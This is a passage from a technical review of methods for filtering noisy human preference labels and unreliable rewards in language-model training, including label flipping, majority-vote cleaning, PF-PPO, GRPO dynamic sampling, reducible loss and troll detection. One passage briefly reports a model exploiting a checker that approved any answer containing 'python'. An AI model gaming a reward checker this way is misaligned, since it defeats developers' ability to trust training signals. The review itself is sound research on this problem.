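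In a small test in the same paper, five students with no robotics training compared 100 pairs of movements to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices contradicted a scoring formula written by experts. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. The students could have preferred a different style of backflip, so some of the contradictions may not have been mistakes.

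Randomly flipped labels are easier for a gate to catch than people's mistakes, because random flips affect obvious comparisons as often as close ones. A reversed label on an obvious comparison is very implausible, so it is easy to catch. People make more mistakes when two answers are similar, and in those cases a wrong label is almost as plausible as a right one.

### Flip, smooth or keep

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used ten reward models to sort real labels. They trained each model on Anthropic-HH, with the data in a different random order. A pair's preference strength is how much higher the chosen reply scores than the rejected one, averaged across the ten models, and the standard deviation shows how far the models differ. One pair, a refusal to give out a singer's home address and a reply that supplied one, had a strength of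 9.16 and a standard deviation of 0.99. The strength was only 0.003 for a pair of nearly identical questions about a running routine.

About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the models scored the rejected reply higher even after training on the label. Wang and colleagues checked the measure by having GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. GPT-4's labels matched the crowd workers' on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

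The researchers then divided the training data into ten equal groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each. The two weakest groups produced models that were worse than guessing. The next two produced models that were right about half the time, and the other six produced useful models. Reversing the labels in the two weakest groups made those groups useful too, so dropping those labels would have lost information.

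A developer can flip labels with a clearly negative strength. Smoothing suits doubtful labels that the developer doesn't want to reverse. It uses the same formula as the conservative loss for random flips. The developer can leave labels with a positive strength as they are, and can use a margin to require a bigger score gap where the preference is stronger.

Wang's team compared reward models trained with flipping, a margin, flipping with a margin, and smoothing with a margin. They then used each model for reinforcement learning, without the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The policy began to change rapidly and erratically late in reinforcement learning when the reward model was trained ordinarily or with a margin alone, but it changed steadily with the three methods that flipped or smoothed doubtful labels. In GPT-4 Turbo's evaluations, all four methods were clearly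 better than ordinary training on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on helpful prompts.

A developer could go further and keep only the pairs with a large and consistent difference, but the evidence for this is mixed. Training on only the strongest tenth of the pairs didn't produce the best reward model, because the model quickly learned superficial patterns that separated the replies. Smoothing these pairs' labels helped, even though most of the labels were probably correct. Requiring the ten models to agree closely would also discard some of the clearest pairs, since the standard deviation was highest at both ends of the scale. Bukharin and colleagues tried keeping only pairs whose learned reward difference exceeded a threshold. The resulting model won 62.6% of its summary comparisons, slightly more than R3M, but only 55.1% of its dialogue comparisons, which was worse than training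 on everything.

Another weakness of preference strength is that all ten models were trained on the labels they were later used to assess. If most crowd workers shared a misconception, every model would learn it, and the wrong labels would get a high strength. Shuffling the data ten times averages out random variation but does not correct a shared mistake.

### Asking models that never saw the labels

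*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) instead used eight public reward models from the top of a public ranking. All eight agreed with 37% of the labels in Anthropic-HH. Four to seven agreed with another 37%, one to three agreed with 19%, and none agreed with 7%. More than a quarter of the labels therefore had the support of fewer than half the models.

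To find out why, the researchers took 40 pairs from each of these four groups and had three people judge them again. Unlike the original crowd workers, these annotators could answer that both replies were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices. The researchers sorted the problems into six causes:

- a plain mistake
- a question whose answer depends on personal taste
- different criteria for a good reply
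- the same criteria applied more or less strictly
- two harmful replies
- two irrelevant or false replies

Among the pairs where all eight models and most annotators rejected the original label, 64% of the problems were plain mistakes. In one case, a user wanted alternatives to board games for a date, and the crowd worker had preferred a reply suggesting board games. Where the annotators disagreed with one another, only 2% of the problems were mistakes, and 94% came from taste, criteria or strictness.

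Source-aware cleaning treats each group differently. It flips the labels that no model supports. In the harmlessness half of the collection, it removes pairs with one to three supporting models, because both replies in those pairs are often bad. It keeps everything else, including most disputes about taste. Based on the published percentages, it flips about 7% of the labels, removes about 8% and leaves about 85% unchanged.

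Yeh and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the original and cleaned data and compared the two models on 100 prompts. GPT-4o judged the model trained on cleaned data at least as good on 77% of them, the highest figure among the new method and ten simpler ones. With three other training methods, the figure was 71% to 73%. Ties count as successes in these figures, so two equally good models would score above 50%. They also report that accuracy at predicting labels rose from 72% to 83%, but they tested each model on the test set of its own dataset. Cleaning flips or removes many of the labels that are hardest to predict, so the cleaned test set was probably easier.

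The three teams found very different shares of doubtful labels in Anthropic-HH. R3M gave a positive error term to 1.2% of its pairs, Wang's ensemble had a negative average for about 25%, and all eight public models rejected 7%. These figures depend on each gate's settings as well as on the data. With $\lambda = 0.3$, for example, R3M assigns an error term to every label with a probability below 70%, and a different $\lambda$ would change the count. A developer therefore can't use any of these figures as the flip rate that the corrected loss requires.

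### A comparison of thirteen methods

The broadest comparison, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, using Llama-3-8B and DPO. It scored the trained models with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table shows average scores for four of the methods. In the two majority-vote columns, the developer removes or repairs a label when more than half of six public reward models disagree with it. The method in the last column keeps only the 6,000 most complex prompts, regardless of their labels.

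| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority vote, remove | Majority vote, flip | LLM judge, remove | Complex prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 | 6.72 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 | 7.03 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 | 6.52 |

Removing labels by majority vote gave the highest score on every dataset. Five of the methods had one version that removed labels and another that flipped them, with 20 results for each version. Removing labels beat no cleaning in 13 of its 20 results, while flipping them did so in only three. Two of those three were on Anthropic-HH, where the 2024 studies had found that flipping helped. Their finding seems to depend on how many plain mistakes that dataset contains.

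Yeh and Li looked at 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The replies to these prompts were generic or invented, so a label favoring either reply was of little use, and flipping it couldn't help. Some flagged labels were correct, so flipping them added false examples, whereas removing them would only have left fewer examples.

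If a gate mostly removes bad prompts, a better model doesn't prove that the gate found wrong labels. The last column of the table supports this reading, since choosing complex prompts beat no cleaning on three datasets, although only barely on HelpSteer2. A developer can test whether a gate detects errors by comparing it with a filter that doesn't use the labels.

Removing the labels that the majority vote rejected also raised the average score in 30 of 32 cases across eight training methods and four datasets. These included all four cases that used DPO with the corrected loss for random flips. Without cleaning, this method scored below ordinary DPO on every dataset, which suggests that real mistakes don't behave like random flips. Across five base models, the majority vote raised the score in 15 of 20 cases, and the five exceptions were all on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

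Removing more data didn't reliably help. Yeh and Li put the best removal rate at 20% to 30%, but their scores don't show a consistent optimum. On UltraFeedback, training on the full dataset gave a score of 4.11. Dropping the pairs with the smallest reward gap lowered the score at every rate they tried, to 3.99 at 10% and 3.73 at 40%.

Their evaluation has the same problem as the win-or-tie figures for source-aware cleaning. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping the labels that all six models rejected gave a model that GPT-4o judged at least as good as the original on 55.5% of prompts, but the average reward fell from 6.3 to 3.2. The reward scores also aren't fully independent of the majority vote. Both come from the same kind of public model, so part of the gain could reflect preferences that such models share. The researchers did compare GPT-4o's judgements with human ones on 50 examples and found strong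 agreement.

### When a correct label looks wrong

The main objection to these gates is that dropping improbable labels removes hard and novel cases along with the mistakes. Suppose a shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, and 50 users prefer an answer with the new period to one with the old. A reward model trained before the change gives each of their labels a probability of 2%. In ordinary training, each label would push the model with a strength of 0.98, so it would learn quickly. R3M at $\lambda = 0.3$ cuts the push to 0.3, but the 50 labels together can still shift the model. A filter with a 10% threshold drops all 50. If the model's probability were below 0.1%, RIME's rule would reverse the labels and train the model to prefer the answer with the old period.

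Cheng's argument for RIME excludes this case by assuming that the reward model already fits every correct label well. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that where the true reward changes abruptly between similar cases, R3M can treat the data as outliers. It then learns nothing more about those cases but does better on the rest. This trade-off is reasonable if the difficult cases are rare and unimportant, but in a deployed product they may involve the newest faults and the most expert users.

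None of the experiments measures how often this happens. GPT-4 agreed with the crowd workers on 16.4% of the 500 pairs that Wang's ensemble rated lowest, so flipping those pairs might have made about 80 correct labels wrong. But GPT-4 can also be wrong about hard cases. Yeh and Li say they can't calculate a false positive rate because nobody knows which labels in these datasets are correct. Average scores can't show how often it happens either, because a gate could remove every correct label on a rare subject and barely change the average.

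One reply is that timing helps, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. A label that still looks implausible after the model has learned the general pattern is therefore more likely to be an error. RIME also repeats its test at every training step, so a label it drops at one step can return once the model has learned enough to rate it as plausible. This helps with hard cases that follow from easier ones, but not with the new returns policy, because nothing in the older data suggests 14 days and the gate keeps out the labels that do.

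A second reply is to judge labels by more than how far they depart from the model's predictions. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, using features that include the lengths of the two responses and the reward margin. This allows errors to be more common in some kinds of pair than in others, whereas the corrected loss assumes one rate for all pairs and R3M assumes that errors are rare. But the reward margin also comes from the model, and the method fits its flip estimates after a warm-up period in which the language model learns from the unfiltered labels.

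Public reward models are not trained on the labels they check, and a majority vote reduces the influence of any one model. But the models can all make the same mistake. For example, every public model released before the shop changed its policy would reject the new answer, and their unanimous vote would make the mistake look more certain.

The developer can also rely on agreement between people. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, collect several judgements of each pair, adjust for how reliable each annotator seems, and weight the pair by

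$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tanh\big((1-H)/\lambda\big) + 1\Big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and $\lambda$ is a scaling constant unrelated to R3M's. With equally reliable annotators and $\lambda = 1$, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. The weight can't fall below one half, so a disputed pair always keeps some influence. A surprising label survives this gate if the annotators agree on it, whatever the reward model predicts.

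Huang and colleagues report that their method gives better results than standard training methods. However, in the re-annotation of Anthropic-HH, disagreement between people usually reflected taste or strictness, so weighting by consensus reduces the influence of minority preferences as well as errors. Weighting by consensus also requires several judgements of the same pair, and most chatbot answers get one rating or none.

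Yeh and colleagues suggest having people recheck the labels that every reward model rejects and assigning extra annotators to pairs on which the models disagree. In a collection the size of Anthropic-HH, every model would reject about 12,000 labels, which would take 200 hours to recheck at a minute each. The recheck needs people with access to current facts, not just more votes, because a reviewer would approve the 50 labels that the automatic gates drop or reverse only if they knew about the new returns policy.

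## Experiments that choose which rewarded samples to train on

Many true signals, meaning those that match the judgement they stand for, would teach the model nothing. A signal is informative only if training on it would improve the model's answers to new requests.

Developers face the same choice during reinforcement learning. The policy generates new answers, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and the developer can train on some and ignore the rest. Researchers have mostly studied this with maths and programming problems, where they can check the answers and see which rewards were wrong, which is seldom possible with user ratings.

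### Using the scores a reward model gets right

A reward model can be more reliable at some reward levels than at others. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, had a model write ten programs for each of 164 problems. They grouped the programs by reward and checked how many in each group worked. Over ten repetitions, the results were consistent for groups with high or low rewards and erratic for groups in between. This is probably because a program with an obvious error, or one that matches a known solution, is easier to judge than one that tries something new.

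Their method, PF-PPO, adds a filter to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the filter picks answers for training by rank. Zhang and colleagues tried three filters. Best-of-N always picks the top answer. Best-random picks the top answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Best-worst picks the top or the bottom answer with equal probability.

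To choose between filters before training, they calculated how well the rewards of the selected answers predicted actual scores:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of a straight-line fit}}{\text{variance of the actual scores}}$$

Each actual score is the share of programs that work in a group with similar rewards, and the fit predicts that share from the group's average reward. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction. On answers from the model before reinforcement learning, $R^2$ was 0.886 without a filter, 0.454 with best-of-N, 0.922 with best-random and 0.952 with best-worst.

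The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three programming tests. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python problems, and the researchers built the harder LeetCode test from 160 competition problems. All methods started from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model. BOND, the strongest competing method overall, trains a model to imitate its own best answers.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
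|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| DPO | 78.4 | 73.7 | 23.0 |
| BOND | 80.8 | 75.2 | 30.0 |
| Standard PPO | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO on all the answers | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-of-N | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

Zhang and colleagues report headline gains of 7.9%, 0.7% and 10.0%. These match relative improvements over Magicoder, an earlier model of similar size, on the first two tests and over BOND on the third. The fairest comparison for the filter is PPO on all the answers, which uses the same samples unfiltered. Best-random beat it by 2.7, 0.9 and 3.2 points. On HumanEval and LeetCode, that means solving about four or five more problems each, and the researchers reported each method's best result from five rounds of training, so some of the difference could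 be luck.

Best-of-N, which keeps only the best answers, did much worse than training on all of them. PPO learns from the contrast between good and bad answers, and this filter removes that contrast. A developer who trained only on answers that users liked could have the same problem.

A softer version of the filter weights each answer by $|R|^k$, where the reward $R$ runs from −1 to 1. With $k=3$, an answer with a reward of 0.9 counts 27 times as much as one with 0.3. The model trained with this weighting solved 81.9% of HumanEval and 76.5% of MBPP, so weighting did about as well as filtering.

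$R^2$ is a less certain guide than the first set of values suggests. In a second comparison by Zhang and colleagues, best-random had an $R^2$ of 0.841, below the unfiltered 0.886, although best-random solved the most HumanEval problems. $R^2$ also rises when a filter keeps scores that are further apart. Suppose rewards take the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally often, and actual scores differ from them by random errors with a variance of 0.05 at every reward level. $R^2$ is then 0.71 for all five values, 0.83 for the two extremes and 0.24 for the top two. Best-worst would therefore look better than best-of-N by $R^2$ even if the reward model were equally reliable at every level.

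The maths results also suggest that avoiding unreliable scores doesn't fully explain PF-PPO's gains. PF-PPO beat standard PPO by 0.4 to 2.8 points on two sets of Chinese school problems. It still gained 1.7 and 0.4 points when the reward came from comparing the final answer with the known solution, which leaves few unreliable scores to avoid. Part of the gain may come from sampling several answers per prompt, which standard PPO doesn't do. In a broader test with a model called Doubao-25k, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.3 points on six of eight kinds of task but didn't improve on programming or science.

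Which scores can be trusted also varies between checkers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a language model that checks its own answers to olympiad maths problems. Its rejections were nearly always right, but it caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was correct. Rule-based maths checkers tend instead to reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, often with unusual notation or formatting. To use PF-PPO on chatbot ratings, a developer would need a trusted set to find out which scores are reliable.

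### Prompts whose answers all earn the same reward

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. Its advantage, which determines the direction and strength of the update, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If four answers earn 1, 1, 1 and 1, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Four rewards of 0 have the same effect.

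When a model always solves or always fails a problem, the rewards produce no update, but a penalty for moving away from the reference model can still change the policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined training on 190 such maths problems. The penalty dominated the updates, which mainly kept the model from changing.

Groups of answers with equal rewards are common. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight answers to each of 24,998 maths prompts from a small model. For 65% to 67% of the prompts, depending on the checker, all eight answers received the same reward. *DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which discards these groups and generates answers to new prompts until the batch is full. Adding it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition,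 from 42 to 50. Four other changes were already in place, so the gain might be different without them.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested a simpler version that drops the groups without replacing them. Adding this filter to a basic training recipe raised the estimated accuracy that training would eventually reach. But when they removed components from their final recipe one at a time, including the filter, most versions reached a similar level and differed mainly in efficiency. Permanently removing prompts that the model had solved at least 90% of the time also helped in the basic recipe, but if the model later forgets how to solve these prompts, it won't be trained on them again.

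Dynamic sampling can take a lot of extra compute. In one run, *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) discarded 60.7% of the groups, so it had to generate about 2.5 groups for each one used. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) treats this as too wasteful for very large models and instead encourages more varied answers, which cut the rate of equal-reward groups by 17%. Results also vary, and in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about 75 steps.

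The filter affects hard prompts most. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that eight attempts all fail and the filter discards the problem. With 32 attempts, the chance falls to 19%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore gives harder prompts more attempts, so that training doesn't concentrate on problems of medium difficulty.

Discarding groups where every answer failed also changes what the model learns from the rest. On hard problems, a group with a correct answer almost always contains wrong ones too, so the filter hardly changes the average advantage of correct answers. But many wrong answers are in the failed groups, where their advantage is zero, so removing them raises the average penalty on wrong answers. At a 5% success rate with eight attempts, that penalty becomes about 3.3 times as large. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that this makes training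 inefficient because the model learns to avoid particular mistakes more than to repeat its rare successes.

### How one wrong reward gets through

Dynamic sampling keeps a group of answers when their rewards differ, regardless of why they differ. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct, but the checker wrongly rejects one. The rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The filter keeps the group instead of dropping it, and training penalises the rejected answer three times as strongly as it reinforces each of the others.

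| Rewards | Advantage of each 1 | Advantage of each 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | none present |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

A single wrong reward has a stronger effect in a larger group. When one answer in a group of $G$ gets a different reward from all the others, its advantage has magnitude $\sqrt{G-1}$. If one of 16 correct answers is falsely rejected, its advantage is −3.87.

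These errors can make up much of the training signal once a model is good. For example, a model might always solve 80 of 100 prompts and sometimes solve the other 20. If it gives four answers per prompt and the checker wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers at random, about 28 of the 80 mastered prompts will show a false difference in reward, which is more than the 20 prompts the model can still learn from. The filter fills the batch with more groups in the same proportions, but it doesn't create this imbalance, because the groups it discards would have contributed nothing.

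Random false rejections penalise different kinds of answer each time, so their effects cancel out on average, but not if the checker always rejects "0.5" when it expects "1/2". Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but false approvals that the model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or ruin it. In one experiment they describe, a checker falsely approved answers containing the word "python". The model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker.

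In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short programming problems and reversed the test results for either 10% of individual answers or 10% of whole groups of answers. With Qwen3 8B, the best score on held-out problems was 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 with group errors and 0.864 with single-answer errors. GLM4 9B showed the same pattern, at 0.905, 0.900 and 0.866. The single-answer results come from only one or two runs per model, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

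This pattern arises partly because reversing a group with identical rewards, such as changing 1, 1, 1, 1 to 0, 0, 0, 0, still gives no update. Reversing a mixed group flips the sign of every advantage, but if this happens to 10% of groups, the average advantage keeps the correct sign and 80% of its normal size.

Real errors fall between these two cases. Xin estimated a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors within a group, though some of it may reflect how hard each prompt was. So a checker should wrongly reject a single answer in a group less often than in the invented example. But if it rejects every correct answer to a prompt, the prompt looks impossibly hard. The filter then discards the prompt, and the developer may never notice the mistake.

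### Choosing prompts of medium difficulty

Some filters go further and drop prompts that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, justify this with a lower bound on how far the best achievable policy differs from the starting one:

$$\text{difference} \ge \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

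Here $p$ is the success rate and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The numerator is the variance of the reward, which is 0.25 for a problem the model solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 10% of the time, and zero for problems it always solves or always fails.

The researchers generated 16 answers per prompt and kept prompts whose success rates fell in a range around one half. Training on these prompts raised the average score on five maths tests by 4.2 points over ordinary GRPO for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Filtered training also overtook ordinary training in less than half the steps. The smaller model's most striking gain, 10 points on AIME, is weaker evidence than it looks, because each problem is worth 3.3 points and the gain is only three problems. The choice of range also mattered,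 since dropping only the prompts that the smaller model always failed gave an average of 24.9, below the 26.3 it reached without any filter.

Reward variance can come from a bad checker as well as from a problem of the right difficulty. If a checker rejects 30% of correct answers, a problem the model has mastered will appear to have a 70% success rate, and a filter that accepts rates from 25% to 75% would keep it. User ratings have a similar problem. If half of users want recipes in grams and half want cups, users will approve answers in grams about half the time. This gives the highest possible variance, but more training can't produce one answer that suits everyone.

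In *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), removing prompts with no variance in reward reduced instability, but training on the remaining hard prompts still became unstable when the model hit on rare correct answers.

### Separating what is new from what is noise

A model's own loss can't distinguish a surprising truth from a mistake. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, propose comparing it with the loss of a second model, trained on data set aside for the purpose:

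$$\text{reducible loss} = L_{\text{current model}} - L_{\text{held-out model}}$$

Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. In an invented example, the current model gives each of two ratings a probability of 2%. In the first, a user prefers an answer that states a shop's new 14-day returns period. The second is a misclick in favour of an answer with the wrong amount of flour. The held-out model was trained on recent ratings about returns.

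| Rating | Current model | Held-out model | Current loss | Held-out loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New returns period | 2% | 80% | 3.91 | 0.22 | 3.69 |
| Wrong amount of flour | 2% | 4% | 3.91 | 3.22 | 0.69 |

A filter based only on the current model would treat these ratings alike. Ranking by reducible loss puts the rating about returns first because other data supports it. A rating that the current model already predicts well also gets a low score, since it has little loss left to reduce.

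Ideally, a developer would train on each sample separately and measure how much the predictions on held-out data improved. Bayes' rule makes this separate training unnecessary, because a sample improves predictions of the held-out data by as much as the held-out data improves predictions of the sample. The exact calculation still needs a second model trained on both the held-out data and everything the current model has seen. Mindermann and colleagues reduced the computation by using a small model trained only on the held-out data. In a test on handwritten digits, the approximate ranking of samples had a correlation of 0.51 with the most exact one they could compute.

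At each training step, the method scored a set of samples and trained the model on the highest-scoring tenth. The table compares the final accuracy of models trained with this and other selection methods. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs, and Clothing-1M contains about a million clothing pictures from the web, many with wrong labels.

| Dataset | Random | Highest loss | Largest gradient | Lowest held-out loss | Highest reducible loss |
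|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 61% | 60% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% random label noise | 85% | 28% | 23% | 62% | 91% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 64% | 48% | 72% |

Choosing the samples with the highest losses worked on clean data but failed badly once the researchers corrupted a tenth of the labels, because it kept selecting the corrupted ones. Choosing the lowest held-out losses avoids these labels but keeps selecting samples the model has already learned. The formula therefore needs both parts. On Clothing-1M, selecting by reducible loss took 2 passes through the data to reach 69% accuracy, compared with 30 for random selection. It reduced total computation by a factor of only about 2.7, because scoring the samples also takes computation.

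These experiments trained classifiers on fixed labels. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, but the evidence in the table doesn't show that it would work for chatbot ratings.

Reducible loss is a cheap estimate of a sample's influence, which is how much training on that sample changes the loss on held-out data. For a small training step of size $\eta$,

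$$\text{change in held-out loss} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{held-out}} \cdot g_{\text{sample}},$$

where each $g$ is a gradient, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the sample also helps with the held-out data. A redundant sample has a small gradient and little influence. A wrong label often has a large gradient that points the wrong way, so training on it makes the held-out loss worse. Selecting by the size of the gradient ignores this difference, which helps explain why it reached only 23% on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels. Methods that estimate the effect on held-out loss more directly exist, but Mindermann and colleagues note that they need much more computation.

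Any method of this kind depends on its held-out data. If the held-out ratings come from before the shop changed its returns policy, both models will assign the new answer a probability of 2%, and its reducible loss will be zero. If the ratings come from users who share a misconception, the held-out model will learn it, and the method will prioritize samples that repeat it. A trusted set of ratings avoids the second problem, but it must also be recent to avoid the first.

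Rare subjects are harder to protect. When Mindermann and colleagues made some kinds of image scarce, their method selected somewhat fewer of them, and they warn that selection could affect minority groups in either direction. If a held-out set has no ratings of an obscure product, it gives little basis for judging feedback about that product, and honest and malicious complaints about it could both have almost no measured influence.

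## Experiments that judge the user and not only the rating

The gates described so far examine each rating or sample on its own, but many users have a history of earlier ratings. If a user's last ten ratings look careless, the eleventh deserves less trust, even if nothing about it looks wrong. Researchers have tested gates that use this history, mostly on simulated users and paid raters. These gates can catch false ratings that look plausible individually, but they can also exclude people who honestly disagree with the majority.

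### Helpers and trolls

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test called SafetyMix to compare gates on single examples with gates on users. Each simulated user supplies about ten short messages and labels each one safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. The messages come from a pool of 30,000 written by crowdworkers, with known correct labels. Half are ordinary, and half are deliberately hard, such as an insult with no rude words. Each run used only 200 training messages, or about 20 users, because more would have made the task too easy.

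Honest users, whom the researchers called helpers, sent ordinary messages and labelled them correctly. The other half of the users in each run were trolls of one of six kinds:

- ordinary trolls, who reverse 80% of their labels
- master trolls, who do the same with hard messages
- lazy trolls, who label 80% of their messages at random
- safe trolls, who mark everything safe
- unsafe trolls, who mark everything unsafe
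- gaslight trolls, who send only hard, unsafe messages and mark them all safe

All the gates start with cross-validation. The developer splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. Per-example removal drops every label that differs from the prediction. Per-user removal drops everything from any user whose share of differing labels exceeds a threshold. The combined gate drops those users and then applies per-example removal to everyone else.

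The soft score doesn't reject whole users. It scores each label as

$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)g,$$

where $f$ is the probability that the model gives to the label, $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a doubtful label with $f = 0.3$ scores 0.6 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but 0.3 if they also average 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the label in the first case and drop it in the second.

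The table shows the classifier's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, counting safe and unsafe messages equally. Perfect removal uses the researchers' record of which labels the trolls falsified.

| Users mixed with helpers | No gate | Per example | Per user | Combined | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Ordinary trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
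| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, per-example removal cut the error rate from 31% to 19%, and the combined gate cut it to 12%. Perfect removal still left an error rate of 8%, because the classifier had fewer examples to learn from. Per-user removal did worse than per-example removal because it discards the correct labels of the trolls it catches and keeps the false labels of those it misses.

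The combined gate removed 83% of the ordinary trolls' bad examples, but 46% of all the examples it removed were good. It was still worth using when about 40% of all labels were false. With no trolls, the gate raised the error rate from 4% to 5%, so it might do more harm than good for a developer with very few trolls.

### Why a record is easier to judge than a rating

A made-up example shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose a checker is right about 85% of messages, and a troll reverses 80% of labels. The checker's labels differ from an honest user's 15% of the time and from a troll's 71% of the time. They differ from a troll's when the troll reverses the label and the checker is right (0.8 × 0.85), or when the troll labels truthfully and the checker is wrong (0.2 × 0.15). The developer rejects anyone whose labels differ from the checker's more than half the time.

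| Labels per user | Trolls rejected | Honest users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 15% |
| 3 | 80% | 6% |
| 10 | 87% | 0.14% |

When each user has ten labels, the rule rejects only users with at least six disagreements, and an honest user almost never has that many by chance. If 100 of 10,000 users are trolls, the rule rejects about 87 trolls and 14 honest users, so 86% of the rejected users are trolls. The detector for single ratings in the earlier example was more accurate, but only 16% of the ratings it discarded were malicious.

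The calculation assumes that the checker's errors are independent, meaning that an error on one of a user's messages doesn't make an error on the next more likely. Gaslight trolls break this assumption because all their messages are hard in the same way. Suppose the checker labels such messages safe 70% of the time. Its labels then match most of a gaslight troll's, and the rule rejects only 5% of these trolls. But the checker's labels differ 70% of the time from those of an honest user who reports the same kind of message as unsafe, and the rule rejects 85% of these users.

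The SafetyMix results fit this explanation. Per-example removal caught 68% of the bad examples from ordinary trolls but only 12% of those from gaslight trolls, and the combined gate raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. The models that checked the examples had also learned from the trolls' labels. The helpers sent only ordinary messages, so every hard, unsafe message in the training data was labeled "safe". No other label contradicted this, and the two-worlds argument shows that no detector can work in that situation without outside information.

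The result for per-user removal is harder to explain. It removed only examples from gaslight trolls, and it found 63% of them, yet the error rate rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is the lack of correctly labelled hard messages, but perfect removal had an error rate of 5% without any such messages. The 24 messages used to choose the gate's settings and decide when to stop training also included trolls' labels, which may be another cause.

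### A test on real reactions

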